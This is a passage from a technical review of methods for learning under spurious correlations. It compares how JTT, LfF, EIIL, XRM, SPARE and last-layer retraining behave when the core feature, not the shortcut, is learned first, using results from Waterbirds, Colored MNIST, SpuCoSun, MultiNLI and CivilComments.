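Two modified methods try to avoid selecting mislabelled examples. Oh and colleagues select examples on which the network is uncertain rather than those where it contradicts the label. They prove for a simple linear model that high loss makes a wrong label more likely but high uncertainty doesn't. With 30% of Waterbirds labels flipped, their method still reached 81.8% accuracy in the worst group. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* upweights only sets of examples that a simple function can pick out, which excludes randomly scattered labelling errors.

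Either change should prevent some of the harm on a core-first dataset, but neither provides the missing group information. By the uncertainty theorem, uncertain examples lack the features typical of their class, whether those features are core or spurious. If the network relies on the bird, the uncertain images will therefore be those of unusual birds.

### What EIIL does with a core-first reference model

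EIIL splits the training data into environments instead of upweighting mistakes, but it depends even more directly on the reference model. If that model predicts from colour alone, a natural split puts the examples it classifies correctly in one environment and its mistakes in the other. Colour then predicts the label 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, so it looks unstable. If shape is independent of colour given the label, it predicts the label equally well in both and looks stable, so the second stage keeps shape and discards colour.

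EIIL discards the feature that its reference model relies on, which is the desired result when that feature is a shortcut. On standard Colored MNIST, where colour is the shortcut, a classifier that used only colour scored 10.1% on the test set. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that EIIL scored 68.0% with that classifier as its reference model. If colour were the core feature, EIIL would still discard it.

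The paper's label-noise sweep shows where this fails, though it varies how well shape predicts the label, not how easy shape is to learn. Above 20% label noise, EIIL did as well as invariant learning with hand-made environments, or better. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than invariant learning with hand-made environments but better than ERM. Below 10%, it failed while ERM did well. Colour agreed with the training label about 85% of the time, so shape and colour were equally predictive at about 15% noise, midway between the two thresholds.

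Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, isolated predictivity more cleanly with a synthetic experiment. Each input has one core and one spurious number, with the same size and amount of random variation, so neither should be easier to read. They varied how often each feature matched the label, and tested on four datasets in which the spurious feature's agreement with the label ranged from 99.9% to 10%. The table shows the lowest of the four accuracies.

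| Core feature matches label | Spurious feature matches label, on average | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL did much worse than ERM in the one setting where the core feature was more predictive than the shortcut. It did slightly better than ERM when the two features were equally predictive, and its advantage grew as the shortcut became more predictive relative to the core feature. Lin and colleagues suggest that EIIL's first model may sometimes learn both features, which would make its split of the data into groups less clear.

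### Why the training data cannot show which feature is core

One might hope that a cleverer method could look at the training data, work out whether the first network had learned the core feature or the shortcut, and act accordingly. Lin and colleagues prove that this is impossible without further information or assumptions. Their example uses two binary features, which one can think of as shape and colour, in these proportions:

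| | Colour matches label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. These data could have arisen in two different ways.

- The digit's shape determines the label, with 25% noise. The colour depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
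- The colour determines the label, with 15% noise. The shape depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Shape is the core feature in the first history and colour in the second. Mixing the two environments in equal parts and discarding the environment labels gives the same distribution of images and labels under both histories. Any algorithm given only this mixture must treat both histories the same way, so it will fail in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such mixture, another history with a different core feature produces the same data.

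Error-based methods assume that the first feature a network learns is the spurious one. This assumption is reasonable in many settings, but the network's mistakes can't confirm it.

Lin and colleagues then built both datasets. The first is standard Colored MNIST. The second, MCOLOR, makes colour the core feature, which provides the swapped task needed to test error-based methods. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. For comparison, they included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features whose relation to the label is stable across environments, and gave it the true environment labels.

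| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL scored 53 points above ERM when shape was the core feature and 62 points below it when colour was. For LfF, the differences were 7 points above and 6 below. Only IRM did well in both cases, and it had information that the other methods lacked.

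Each method seems to have learned nearly the same classifier on both datasets. If a network follows the two features whenever they agree, the test scores imply that when they disagreed, ERM's predictions followed shape about 7% of the time on both datasets, LfF's around 15% and EIIL's close to 90%. Training accuracy also barely differed between the datasets (86.4% and 86.3% for ERM, 76.7% and 76.6% for LfF), so a user could not have told from it that the core feature had changed.

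LfF did modest damage on MCOLOR, which is a swapped task. No comparable run of JTT seems to have been published. The experiment is a limited test of core-first learning because Lin and colleagues did not track which feature the networks learned first, and colour was both more predictive and probably easier. The labels are also noisy with respect to colour. By the same arithmetic as before, if JTT's first network followed colour, any λ_up above about 1.9 would make shape the better predictor in the second stage. JTT could therefore do more damage here than LfF did, but this is only a calculation.

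*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to four datasets. Its method, XRM, trains two networks on different halves of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM may change that example's training label to the mistaken prediction. This pushes both networks further towards whatever they learned first. XRM then groups the examples by whether either network gets them wrong, and passes the groups to GroupDRO, which trains a classifier to lower its loss on the group where that loss is highest.

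| Core feature | Core matches label | Shortcut matches label | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helped in both datasets where shape was the core feature and hurt in both where colour was. This pattern held whether the core feature was more or less predictive than the shortcut, which suggests that ease of learning was the cause. Pezeshki and colleagues give the same explanation. They expected networks to learn colour faster than shape, and they recommend XRM for problems where the feature learned fastest is spurious.

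The direction of the effect agrees with Lin and colleagues' results, but its size is less certain because the scores seem inconsistent. The second and third datasets have identical pooled training data, so the same ERM procedure should produce the same classifier on both. Yet a score of 67% on the second implies that the network followed shape in about three quarters of disagreements, while 75% on the third implies that it never did. The other matching pair has a similar discrepancy. Perhaps the networks came from different points in training, or the selection procedure differed.

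The problem also occurs in graph data, such as molecules, where the core and spurious features are parts of the graph. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) mixes two environments so that both parts predict the label equally well. Two methods that infer environments failed to recover the original two and did worse than ERM.

Lin and colleagues' solution is to use extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. This works if the core feature's relation to the label stays the same across times or places while the shortcut's relation changes. In the synthetic setting where EIIL scored 16.8%, their method used the time of each example and scored 85.4%, almost the same as IRM with the true environments. They also prove that a split based on the inputs and labels alone can violate the conditions their method needs. Splitting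 examples by a model's mistakes can do this because it can make the core feature itself look unstable.

### Switching the method off

Defenders of JTT can reasonably reply that users can select ERM if upweighting hurts. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) gives JTT's second-stage loss as a weighted sum, which becomes the ordinary ERM loss when the weight on the mistakes, λ_up, is 1. Users already tune λ_up on group-labelled validation data, so they only need to include 1 among the options.

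LfF can also reduce to ERM, though the setting that does this is less obvious. As q approaches 0, the biased network's loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If both networks also start from the same weights and see the same batches, their losses stay equal and every example gets weight W = ½, so the debiased network trains by ERM with its loss halved. At the usual value of q = 0.7, LfF is not guaranteed to reduce to ERM.

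The reply doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because group labels add information that the user needs to identify which feature should not matter and can't get from the images and class labels alone. The outcome is also satisfactory for a core-first dataset, since ERM may already work well there and the user loses little except the compute used to train some unnecessary networks.

Noise probably hurt JTT so much in Oh and colleagues' experiment because the hyperparameter search could not fall back to ERM. The experiment followed JTT's original setup, and at 30% noise JTT scored 2.7% in the worst group, while ERM scored 62.9%. A search that included λ_up = 1 and used a clean validation set should have chosen something close to ERM. The search becomes less reliable if the validation labels are as noisy as the training labels.

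Small validation groups make λ_up harder to choose. If the worst group has 100 images and accuracy on them is 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a search over many settings could select a harmful λ_up by chance, particularly if the harm is only a few points. The validation labels must also record the right spurious feature. Labels for background won't show that upweighting has made a network rely on a photographer's watermark.

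The fallback disappears entirely when there are no group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues compiled results for JTT with and without group-labelled validation data, mostly from earlier papers:

| Dataset | JTT, with group labels for validation | JTT, without | ERM, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
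| CivilComments | 64.3% | 51.0% | 67.2% |

Without group labels, JTT had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on three of the four datasets. The figures come from different experiments, so small differences may not be meaningful, but the drops on CelebA and CivilComments are large. Researchers developed error-based methods on these standard benchmarks, and the methods would presumably do worse on a dataset where the core feature is learned first.

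XRM's main attraction is that it needs no group labels at any stage, but without them it cannot detect when it should not be used. It selects the settings under which its two networks change the most training labels. On a core-first dataset with noisy labels, this criterion could favour networks whose predictions follow the core feature most closely, and XRM would then treat that feature as the shortcut.

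Group-labelled validation data can also be used for training. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a small set of such examples is enough to retrain a network's last layer and reach state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining does this, and it doesn't require the network to learn the shortcut first. A user with enough group labels to know when to switch off JTT may therefore do better to use those labels for training instead.

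## Tests where the two features are learned at overlapping times

In the datasets in this section, the shortcut lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy, often badly, so none of them is core-first. But the early predictions that JTT and SPARE use already depend partly on the core feature. The main examples are Hard Staircase and Hard Domino, which Qiu and colleagues designed, and SpuCoSun, a set of scenes with objects pasted in.

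### Hard Staircase and Hard Domino

Qiu and colleagues made the shortcut in both datasets nearly as hard to learn as the core feature. In Hard Staircase, both features are staircase functions, which a network learns one term at a time. The core feature has degree 14, the shortcut has degree 10, and the correlation strength is 90%. The training set has 60,000 examples, of which about 6,000 are in the minority.

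The staircase lemmas suggest why the learning overlaps here. With these degrees, the label's correlation is about 0.20 with the shortcut's first coordinate and about 0.21 with the core feature's first coordinate. Neither feature has a clear early advantage, even though the shortcut is simpler overall.

Hard Domino stacks two photographs from CIFAR-10. The core half shows a cat or a dog, the spurious half shows a truck or a car, and the two agree in 95% of training images. In the usual Dominoes datasets, the spurious feature is much easier to learn, such as a handwritten 0 or 1. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, so Hard Domino can have at most about 500 minority examples.

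For comparison, Qiu and colleagues ran the same methods on parities, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. One caption in their paper gives the parity shortcut degree 10 and the core feature degree 4, which would make it a core-first dataset. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because the main text reverses these degrees and describes an early spike in the spurious correlation. The parity experiment is therefore a shortcut-first control, and its good results don't show whether group inference works on core-first data.

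### How well the methods found the minority

Let A be the set of examples that a method assigns to the minority and B the true minority. Qiu and colleagues score the match in two ways:

Jaccard score = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,
containment score = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

For JTT, A is the error set, so the containment score is the minority's share of the error set. Dividing it by the minority's share of the training data gives the enrichment. The Jaccard score also penalises a method for minority examples that it misses. If P is the containment score and R is the fraction of the minority that the method finds, then

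1/J = 1/P + 1/R − 1.

On the parity data, JTT and SPARE identified the minority well when they used a network from the right stage of training. On Hard Staircase and Hard Domino, the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time, so tuning T, the number of epochs before JTT collects its mistakes, would not have made JTT identify the minority well.

An error set that scores below 0.5 can still be useful. A set that contained half of the minority and nothing else would score exactly 0.5, and upweighting it could help a lot. The network's performance after the second stage is better evidence, and here it was poor. Qiu and colleagues took the best inferred groups from all the early networks, upsampled them and trained again. They report no improvement from the upsampling, with worst-group accuracies of 0.42 on Hard Staircase and 0.53 on Hard Domino. Both tasks have two classes, so 0.53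 is close to chance and 0.42 is below it.

The core and spurious correlations of an early network show why a good error set is hard to get. Write C and S for the two correlations on group-balanced data. Since C is the sum of the majority and minority accuracies minus 1, and S is their difference,

majority error rate = (1 − C − S) / 2,
minority error rate = (1 − C + S) / 2.

The next table applies these formulas to some invented correlations, with a 10% minority as in Hard Staircase:

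| C | S | Majority error | Minority error | Containment | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.9 | 5% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% | 65% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The network in the second row still relies on the shortcut twice as much as on the core feature, but its Jaccard score has dropped below 0.5. The error rates are measured on fresh data. A network that has begun to memorise its training set would make fewer mistakes on that set.

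### Final performance on the two hard datasets

Qiu and colleagues also give the core correlation after training. For the second row below, we assume that the columns of their table are in the same order as the definitions in its caption.

| Training | Hard Staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on data without the spurious correlation | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| ERM on the correlated data | 0.56 | 0.375 |
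| Other debiasing methods, range | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

A core correlation of 0.76 corresponds to 88% accuracy on balanced data, and 0.70 to 85%, so the network misclassifies more than a tenth of new examples even without a shortcut. These core features are hard to learn from the available data, which is one reason an error set contains many difficult majority examples.

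The debiasing methods in the third row did worse than plain ERM. A negative value means the network was wrong about the core feature more often than right, so the second stage had damaged the classifier. Last-layer retraining, which uses true group labels, beat ERM on both datasets. The ERM network's inner layers must therefore have contained information about the core feature that its predictions did not fully reflect.

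These results are good evidence that applying JTT or SPARE to a dataset with a spurious correlation can make performance worse. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because Qiu and colleagues chose both datasets to be difficult.

### SpuCoSun: the same scenes with easier or harder objects

Hard Domino differs from the usual Dominoes datasets in both features. A cleaner experiment would change only the difficulty of the shortcut. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) did this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, using two versions of the SpuCoSun dataset.

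The core feature is the type of scene in a photograph, which is recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. The shortcut is an object in the middle of the picture. Joshi and colleagues generated the objects with a text-to-image model, cut them out with a segmentation model and pasted them onto the photographs. Each kind of scene usually appears with its own category of object:

| Scene | Objects in SpuCoSun | Object in SpuCoSun (Fast) |
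|---|---|---|
| Recreational | basketball, golf ball, tennis ball | golf ball |
| Residential | pumpkin, watermelon, broccoli | watermelon |
| Cultural | muffin, bagel, pretzel | bagel |
| Infrastructure | waste container, can, barrel | barrel |

The objects in the first version are more varied, so a network learns the shortcut more slowly. The images are otherwise the same, including the correlation strength of 98.5%. The remaining 1.5% of each class is split equally between the other three object categories. How well the shortcut predicts the class therefore cannot explain a difference between the two versions.

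According to Joshi and colleagues, networks learn the object before the scene in both versions. In the slower version, however, networks already use the scene for some predictions early in training. SpuCoSun thus brings the times at which networks learn the two features closer together.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. Group balancing draws equal numbers from every true group during training. GroupDRO also uses the true groups.

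| Method | Uses true training groups | SpuCoSun | SpuCoSun (Fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | no | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | no | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | no | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Group balancing | yes | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 65.5% | 64.7% |

The slower shortcut harms ERM less, as expected, but it is harder for JTT and SPARE to correct. JTT improves on ERM by 42 percentage points in the fast version and 27 in the slow one. It trails group balancing by 1 point in the fast version and 14 in the slow one, while SPARE goes from 2 points ahead of group balancing to 8 points behind.

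Joshi and colleagues checked the inferred groups directly and found that the methods put a larger fraction of minority examples in the majority group when the shortcut was learned slowly. This is expected when the two features are learned at overlapping times, because a network that can recognise a playground early in training will classify some playgrounds correctly even if there is a bagel in the middle.

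SPARE's results could instead reflect variety within the shortcut, which the experiment changes at the same time as partial reliance on the scene. The method depends on one cluster of outputs in each class containing the examples that follow the shortcut. With three types of object per category, a cluster boundary might fall between basketballs and golf balls, both of which belong to the majority.

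Both versions of SpuCoSun are also demanding tests for JTT. With a 1.5% minority, JTT can give the two groups equal weight only if the first network's error rate is about 66 times as high on the minority as on the majority. Even a few unclear scenes in the majority can prevent this.

The result is also limited because Joshi and colleagues trained only the final projection layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. The features were already in the network, so training only had to pick them out. The result shows that the overlap can hurt group inference in that setting, but a network that has to learn its features from scratch could behave differently.

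### Why EIIL does not follow the pattern

EIIL scored 1.5 points higher on the slow version than on the fast one, while JTT and SPARE scored lower. EIIL's standard deviations over three runs were 1.3 and 3.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2 points and the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. JTT's 7.7-point drop is much larger than its variation between runs.

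EIIL's results also depend on the method that trains on its inferred groups. In these experiments that method is GroupDRO, so the fair comparison is with GroupDRO on the true groups, and EIIL matches it to within half a point in both versions. On the slow version, EIIL falls far behind only some of the methods with known groups, such as group balancing, although Joshi and colleagues write that it falls far behind such methods in general. Either EIIL inferred the groups well enough, or errors in the groups have little effect on GroupDRO.

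EIIL's way of splitting the data could also help a little. It looks for groups on which the loss would change most if one rescaled the reference model's outputs. For a single example, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that scale is

(average of the class scores, weighted by the model's probabilities) − (score of the correct class).

With two classes, this derivative is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the example, so the ideal split is the same as JTT's. With four classes, it can be negative for a near miss. Suppose a model gives one wrong class a score of 2, the correct class 1.9 and the other two −2. The weighted average of the scores is about 1.88, just below the correct class's score, so the derivative is slightly negative. EIIL would tend to group this example with the correctly classified ones, while JTT would add it to the error set. If many of the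 early mistakes on majority images are near misses like this, EIIL's groups would be cleaner than JTT's, though Joshi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their results with another network suggest not reading too much into EIIL's apparent immunity. Using a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, they obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | SpuCoSun | SpuCoSun (Fast) |
|---|---|---|
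| ERM | 47.8% | 38.6% |
| SPARE | 86.1% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Group balancing | 77.7% | 78.9% |

With the vision transformer, EIIL now does worse when the shortcut is slow, while SPARE does slightly better. Both also beat group balancing, which uses the true labels. Every method improves with the vision transformer, and the speed of the shortcut seems to matter much less than it did for JTT with the ResNet. The comparison does not include JTT, so it is unclear whether a better pretrained network would also have removed JTT's disadvantage.

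Anyone with group labels for a validation set can check for this problem before training a second network. Joshi and colleagues applied each method's inference step to the validation images and measured how often it correctly identified them as majority or minority. This accuracy correlated with final worst-group accuracy, though less strongly for SPARE. Using it to choose settings took about 100 times less compute than running the whole method for each combination of settings.

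### Retraining the last layer

If early mistakes are unreliable, one alternative is to use a small set of examples with known groups. In Deep Feature Reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network by ERM as usual, then refit only its last layer on a held-out set with balanced groups, much as one does to measure decoded correlation.

On Waterbirds, a network's inner layers can represent the core feature, the bird, surprisingly well even when the background is just as predictive in training. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on data in which the background always agreed with the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network misclassified so many ordinary images because its last layer gave the background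 too much weight.

A simplified model from Qiu and colleagues shows how a network can know the core feature and still get minority examples wrong. Suppose its output is γ_c f_c + γ_s f_s, where f_c and f_s are the core and spurious features, each +1 or −1, and γ_c and γ_s are their weights. At correlation strength λ, the loss is

L = −λ log σ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log σ(γ_c − γ_s),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term comes from majority examples and the second from minority examples.

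If training has brought γ_c to 1 and λ is 0.95, the loss is lowest at a γ_s of about 2.2. The output on a minority example is then 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 times the correct label, so the network gets it wrong. Setting γ_s = γ_c in the condition for the minimum shows when this stops:

e^(2γ_c) = (3λ − 1) / (1 − λ).

At λ = 0.95, the core weight γ_c must exceed about 1.8 before the best shortcut weight γ_s is small enough for the model to classify minority examples correctly. On balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the best γ_s is zero for any γ_c. Refitting the last layer on balanced data therefore helps as soon as the network has learned something about the core feature, whether it learned the shortcut earlier or at the same time.

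The measured weights are consistent with this. In one of Qiu and colleagues' staircase experiments, the last layer's average weight on core neurons was 1.8 times its average weight on spurious neurons. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 17, while retraining on the original, correlated data with strong regularisation raised it only to 2.1.

On Hard Domino, last-layer retraining recovered a bit more than half of the gap between ERM on correlated data and ERM on uncorrelated data, but on Hard Staircase it recovered less than a third. The rest of the gap probably remains because the inner layers had not learned the core features well, which retraining the last layer cannot fix.

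Last-layer retraining scored 67.3% and 68.2% on the two versions of SpuCoSun, a difference within the variation between runs, so how quickly the shortcut is learned barely affected its score. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Joshi and colleagues left most of the pretrained network unchanged throughout, so both versions started from the same representation of the scenes.

The method should also be safe on core-first data, since the shortcut doesn't predict the label in a balanced set, but it requires group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that they could not decode the core feature with high accuracy when the correlation was perfect and the shortcut was far simpler than the core feature, as with digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

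### Ranking examples by loss

JTT treats every mistake alike, whether the network was nearly right or confidently wrong. When the two features are learned at overlapping times, minority examples still have higher losses on average, so ranking examples by loss might separate the groups better than dividing them into right and wrong. LfF's weights use some of this information. Qiu and colleagues discuss another approach, which LaBonte and colleagues proposed in 2023 for last-layer retraining. It uses an early-stopped network to select examples with a high loss, or examples on which its predictions differ most from those of a network trained for longer.

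Ranking still requires a good stopping time and a choice of how many examples to select. How well it can work depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are. For example, suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, the minority makes up 5% of the data, and a method selects the 5% of examples with the highest scores.

| Gap between the groups' average scores | Minority share of selected examples |
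|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 23% |
| 2 standard deviations | 52% |
| 3 standard deviations | 77% |

Overlapping learning would fall somewhere in the middle rows. Even with a gap of one standard deviation, which is larger than in most comparisons between groups, three quarters of the selected examples would come from the majority. With no gap, as in an ideal core-first dataset, the ranking contains no information about groups. Mislabelled examples would harm a ranking more than they would harm JTT, because they tend to be at the very top.

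### Perturbing the inputs of a fully trained network

Kumar's blur test infers groups without needing a stopping time. Retraining with these groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Kumar reports 85.8% for the same procedure with the true groups, so the inferred groups provided most of the gain that the true groups did.

Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to the minority, which had 240 images in total. This gives a containment score of 0.37 and a Jaccard score of 0.32, below the 0.5 that JTT and SPARE also failed to reach on the two hard datasets. Judging a method by its Jaccard score alone can be misleading, because with a 5% minority, a containment score of 0.37 still means an enrichment of about 7, which can be enough.

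Some of the improvement may come from balancing the classes rather than from finding the minority. Kumar splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and samples the four sets equally often. This raises waterbirds from 23% to 50% of the training weight, even if the flags are meaningless. By the reported rates, waterbirds on land go from 1.2% to about 13%, and landbirds on water from 3.8% to about 9%. Accordingly, accuracy rose much more for waterbirds on land, the worst group, than for landbirds on water, where it went from 77.8% to 81.0%. Qiu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which balancing the classes did about as well as more sophisticated methods on real datasets. A run with balanced classes and no flags would show how much the blur contributed, but Kumar does not report one.

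It is also uncertain why the blur works. Kumar attributes it to memorisation, but a network that had learned to recognise landbirds might also switch to "waterbird" on a blurred image, because the colour of the lake is the only cue left. The test would then detect disagreement between coarse and fine features, regardless of which the network learned first.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for other datasets. If the method works because of memorisation, it should fail on core-first data, where the memorised examples would be odd or mislabelled ones from both groups. If it works because the background is coarse, it could work on some core-first datasets, as long as the shortcut survives the blur better than the core feature does. It would fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a small watermark.

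Waterbirds cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its shortcut is both coarse and easy to learn. Kumar also used a single blur strength and did not compare the method with JTT or SPARE under the same conditions. Hard Domino would be a better test, because both halves of each image are photographs of the same size, so a blur should damage them about equally.

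## Which order holds in widely used benchmarks

Nobody seems to have counted how many real datasets are shortcut-first, overlapping or core-first. The standard benchmarks can't show how common each type is, because researchers mostly chose them because models fail on them. If ERM does well in every group of a dataset, a robustness method has nothing to improve, so the dataset is unlikely to become a benchmark. This selection would exclude most core-first datasets.

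A hypothetical example shows how strong this filter could be. Suppose 60% of all datasets with a spurious correlation are core-first, and ERM has poor worst-group accuracy on 5% of those and on 70% of the rest. If researchers keep only the datasets where ERM has poor worst-group accuracy, about 10% of their benchmarks will be core-first.

Designers of synthetic benchmarks apply the filter more directly. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Debiasing* that these designers build in severe bias on purpose, usually by pairing certain labels with certain shortcuts more than 95% of the time. Designers also tend to pick simple shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that models relied almost exclusively on the shortcut when it was as simple as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark.

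### Evidence from JTT's error sets

A core-first dataset should give an enrichment near 1. In *Just Train Twice*, the worst group's enrichment ranges from 2.2 in MultiNLI to 15.9 in Waterbirds, so that group was overrepresented among early mistakes on all four standard datasets.

The gap between the enrichments of 2.2 on MultiNLI and 15.9 on Waterbirds exaggerates the difference in how much the two networks relied on a shortcut. Enrichment is the group's error rate divided by the overall error rate, so it cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall error rate. A first network that misclassified 20% of MultiNLI would have an enrichment of at most 5, even if it got every example in the worst group wrong. To reach 15.9 on Waterbirds, the first network must have misclassified at most 6.3% of the training images.

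The Waterbirds error set also contains many examples on which the shortcut works. Waterbirds on water are enriched 2.4 times, although their background points to the right label. Multiplying by the groups' training shares, and taking waterbirds on land as the worst group, gives roughly this composition:

| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 15.9 | 19% |
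| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 2.4 | 53% |
| Landbird, either background | 76.8% | 0.4 | 28% |

More than half of the error set therefore comes from the majority. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a network early in training tends to predict "landbird" whatever the background.

Comparing the two groups of waterbirds removes most of that effect, since both belong to the rare class. The network misclassified waterbirds on land 6.6 times as often as waterbirds on water (15.9 divided by 2.4). If it had learned the bird first, the ratio would be close to 1. Waterbirds was therefore not core-first for this network, though results from one stopping time cannot show whether it was shortcut-first or overlapping. The low worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured after a single epoch suggests it was shortcut-first.

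When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell by 6%. These images are majority examples, so they probably helped by balancing the classes. Some of JTT's success on its best-known benchmark therefore seems to have little to do with finding minority examples.

MultiNLI is the least clear of the four. Its worst group makes up only 2.2% of the error set. The group is 2.2 times as common there as in the training data, which implies that it makes up 1.0% of the training data. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) gives the same share for neutral pairs with a negation word. JTT cannot raise this group's share of the training weight above 2.2%, however large λ_up is, while balancing the six groups would require about 17%.

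### Negation words and identity terms

MultiNLI's shortcut is also rare. By the same group shares, only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word. Of those, 76% are contradictions, so the word is quite informative where it appears. But a classifier that answered "contradiction" for pairs with a negation word and "entailment" for the rest would be right only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer.

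In MultiNLI, a network must learn something other than negation words to fit the 93% of pairs that don't contain one, and most of its early mistakes will be on those pairs. Even if it relied on negation words from the first steps whenever they appeared, its errors could be almost entirely on pairs without them. Shortcut-first and core-first learning are easiest to tell apart when the shortcut has an informative value in every example, as the background does in Waterbirds.

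Qiu and colleagues found that group inference recovered the groups poorly on real datasets. They also doubt that negation words in MultiNLI, or identity terms in CivilComments, can be separated from the meaning of the text. Liu and colleagues print a MultiNLI example in which the first sentence states that the speaker and Vrenna both fought a man, and the second reads "Neither Vrenna nor myself have ever fought him." The negation makes the second sentence contradict the first, so a classifier that responds to it is partly responding to the meaning of the text.

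*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses surface patterns in the text. A language model proposes patterns as short programs without seeing the labels, and only patterns that are associated with a label in two separate portions of the data are kept. Another model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label.

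One could, for example, replace the second sentence above with "Vrenna and I avoided every fight with him", which still contradicts the first but contains no negation word. This suggests that negation words can be separated from contradiction in many cases. The rewrites are not perfectly controlled, though, because they remove patterns that occur together, which can inflate the apparent effect of each.

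On MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six (both are language models from before 2020). One pattern was associated with contradictions at an odds ratio of 10, but neither model used it. This may be the closest thing to a count of harmless spurious correlations, because Ravuru and Srivastava chose the patterns for their association with a label and not for a model's errors. However, the count covers only one dataset, which researchers already knew for its shortcuts. An unused pattern also doesn't prove that a network learned the core features first, since the network may have used the pattern early and dropped it.

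In two datasets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found thirteen testable patterns that were strongly associated with the sentiment label, and BERT used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava don't regard these patterns as spurious, because they consist of sentiment words, which are how a review expresses the label. An automatic count of harmless spurious correlations would have to exclude such cases.

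In CivilComments, by contrast, both models used all ten of the patterns found, six of which contain identity terms. Qiu and colleagues' doubt seems better founded here. When Ravuru and Srivastava debiased a classifier using their patterns instead of a list of common insults, for all eight identities it became more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Mentions of a group evidently help a classifier recognise abuse aimed at that group, so treating them as purely spurious makes that abuse harder to detect.

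The choice of model matters for text as well. On HANS, which tests whether classifiers rely on overlapping words, BERT scored about 52%, close to chance, and RoBERTa scored 74%. But in the worst group of CivilComments, BERT scored 59% and RoBERTa scored 56%. Better pretraining may therefore make one shortcut benign without making another less harmful.

### Low worst-group accuracy without a shortcut

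A classifier can do badly on one group for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The group may belong to a rare class, contain unusually hard or mislabelled examples, or be missing from the training data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found large class imbalance in three of the four standard benchmarks. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* identifies MultiNLI as the exception, so class imbalance cannot explain the accuracy gap between its groups.

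Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted twelve datasets by the kinds of imbalance they contain. To measure spurious correlation they use the normalised mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y,

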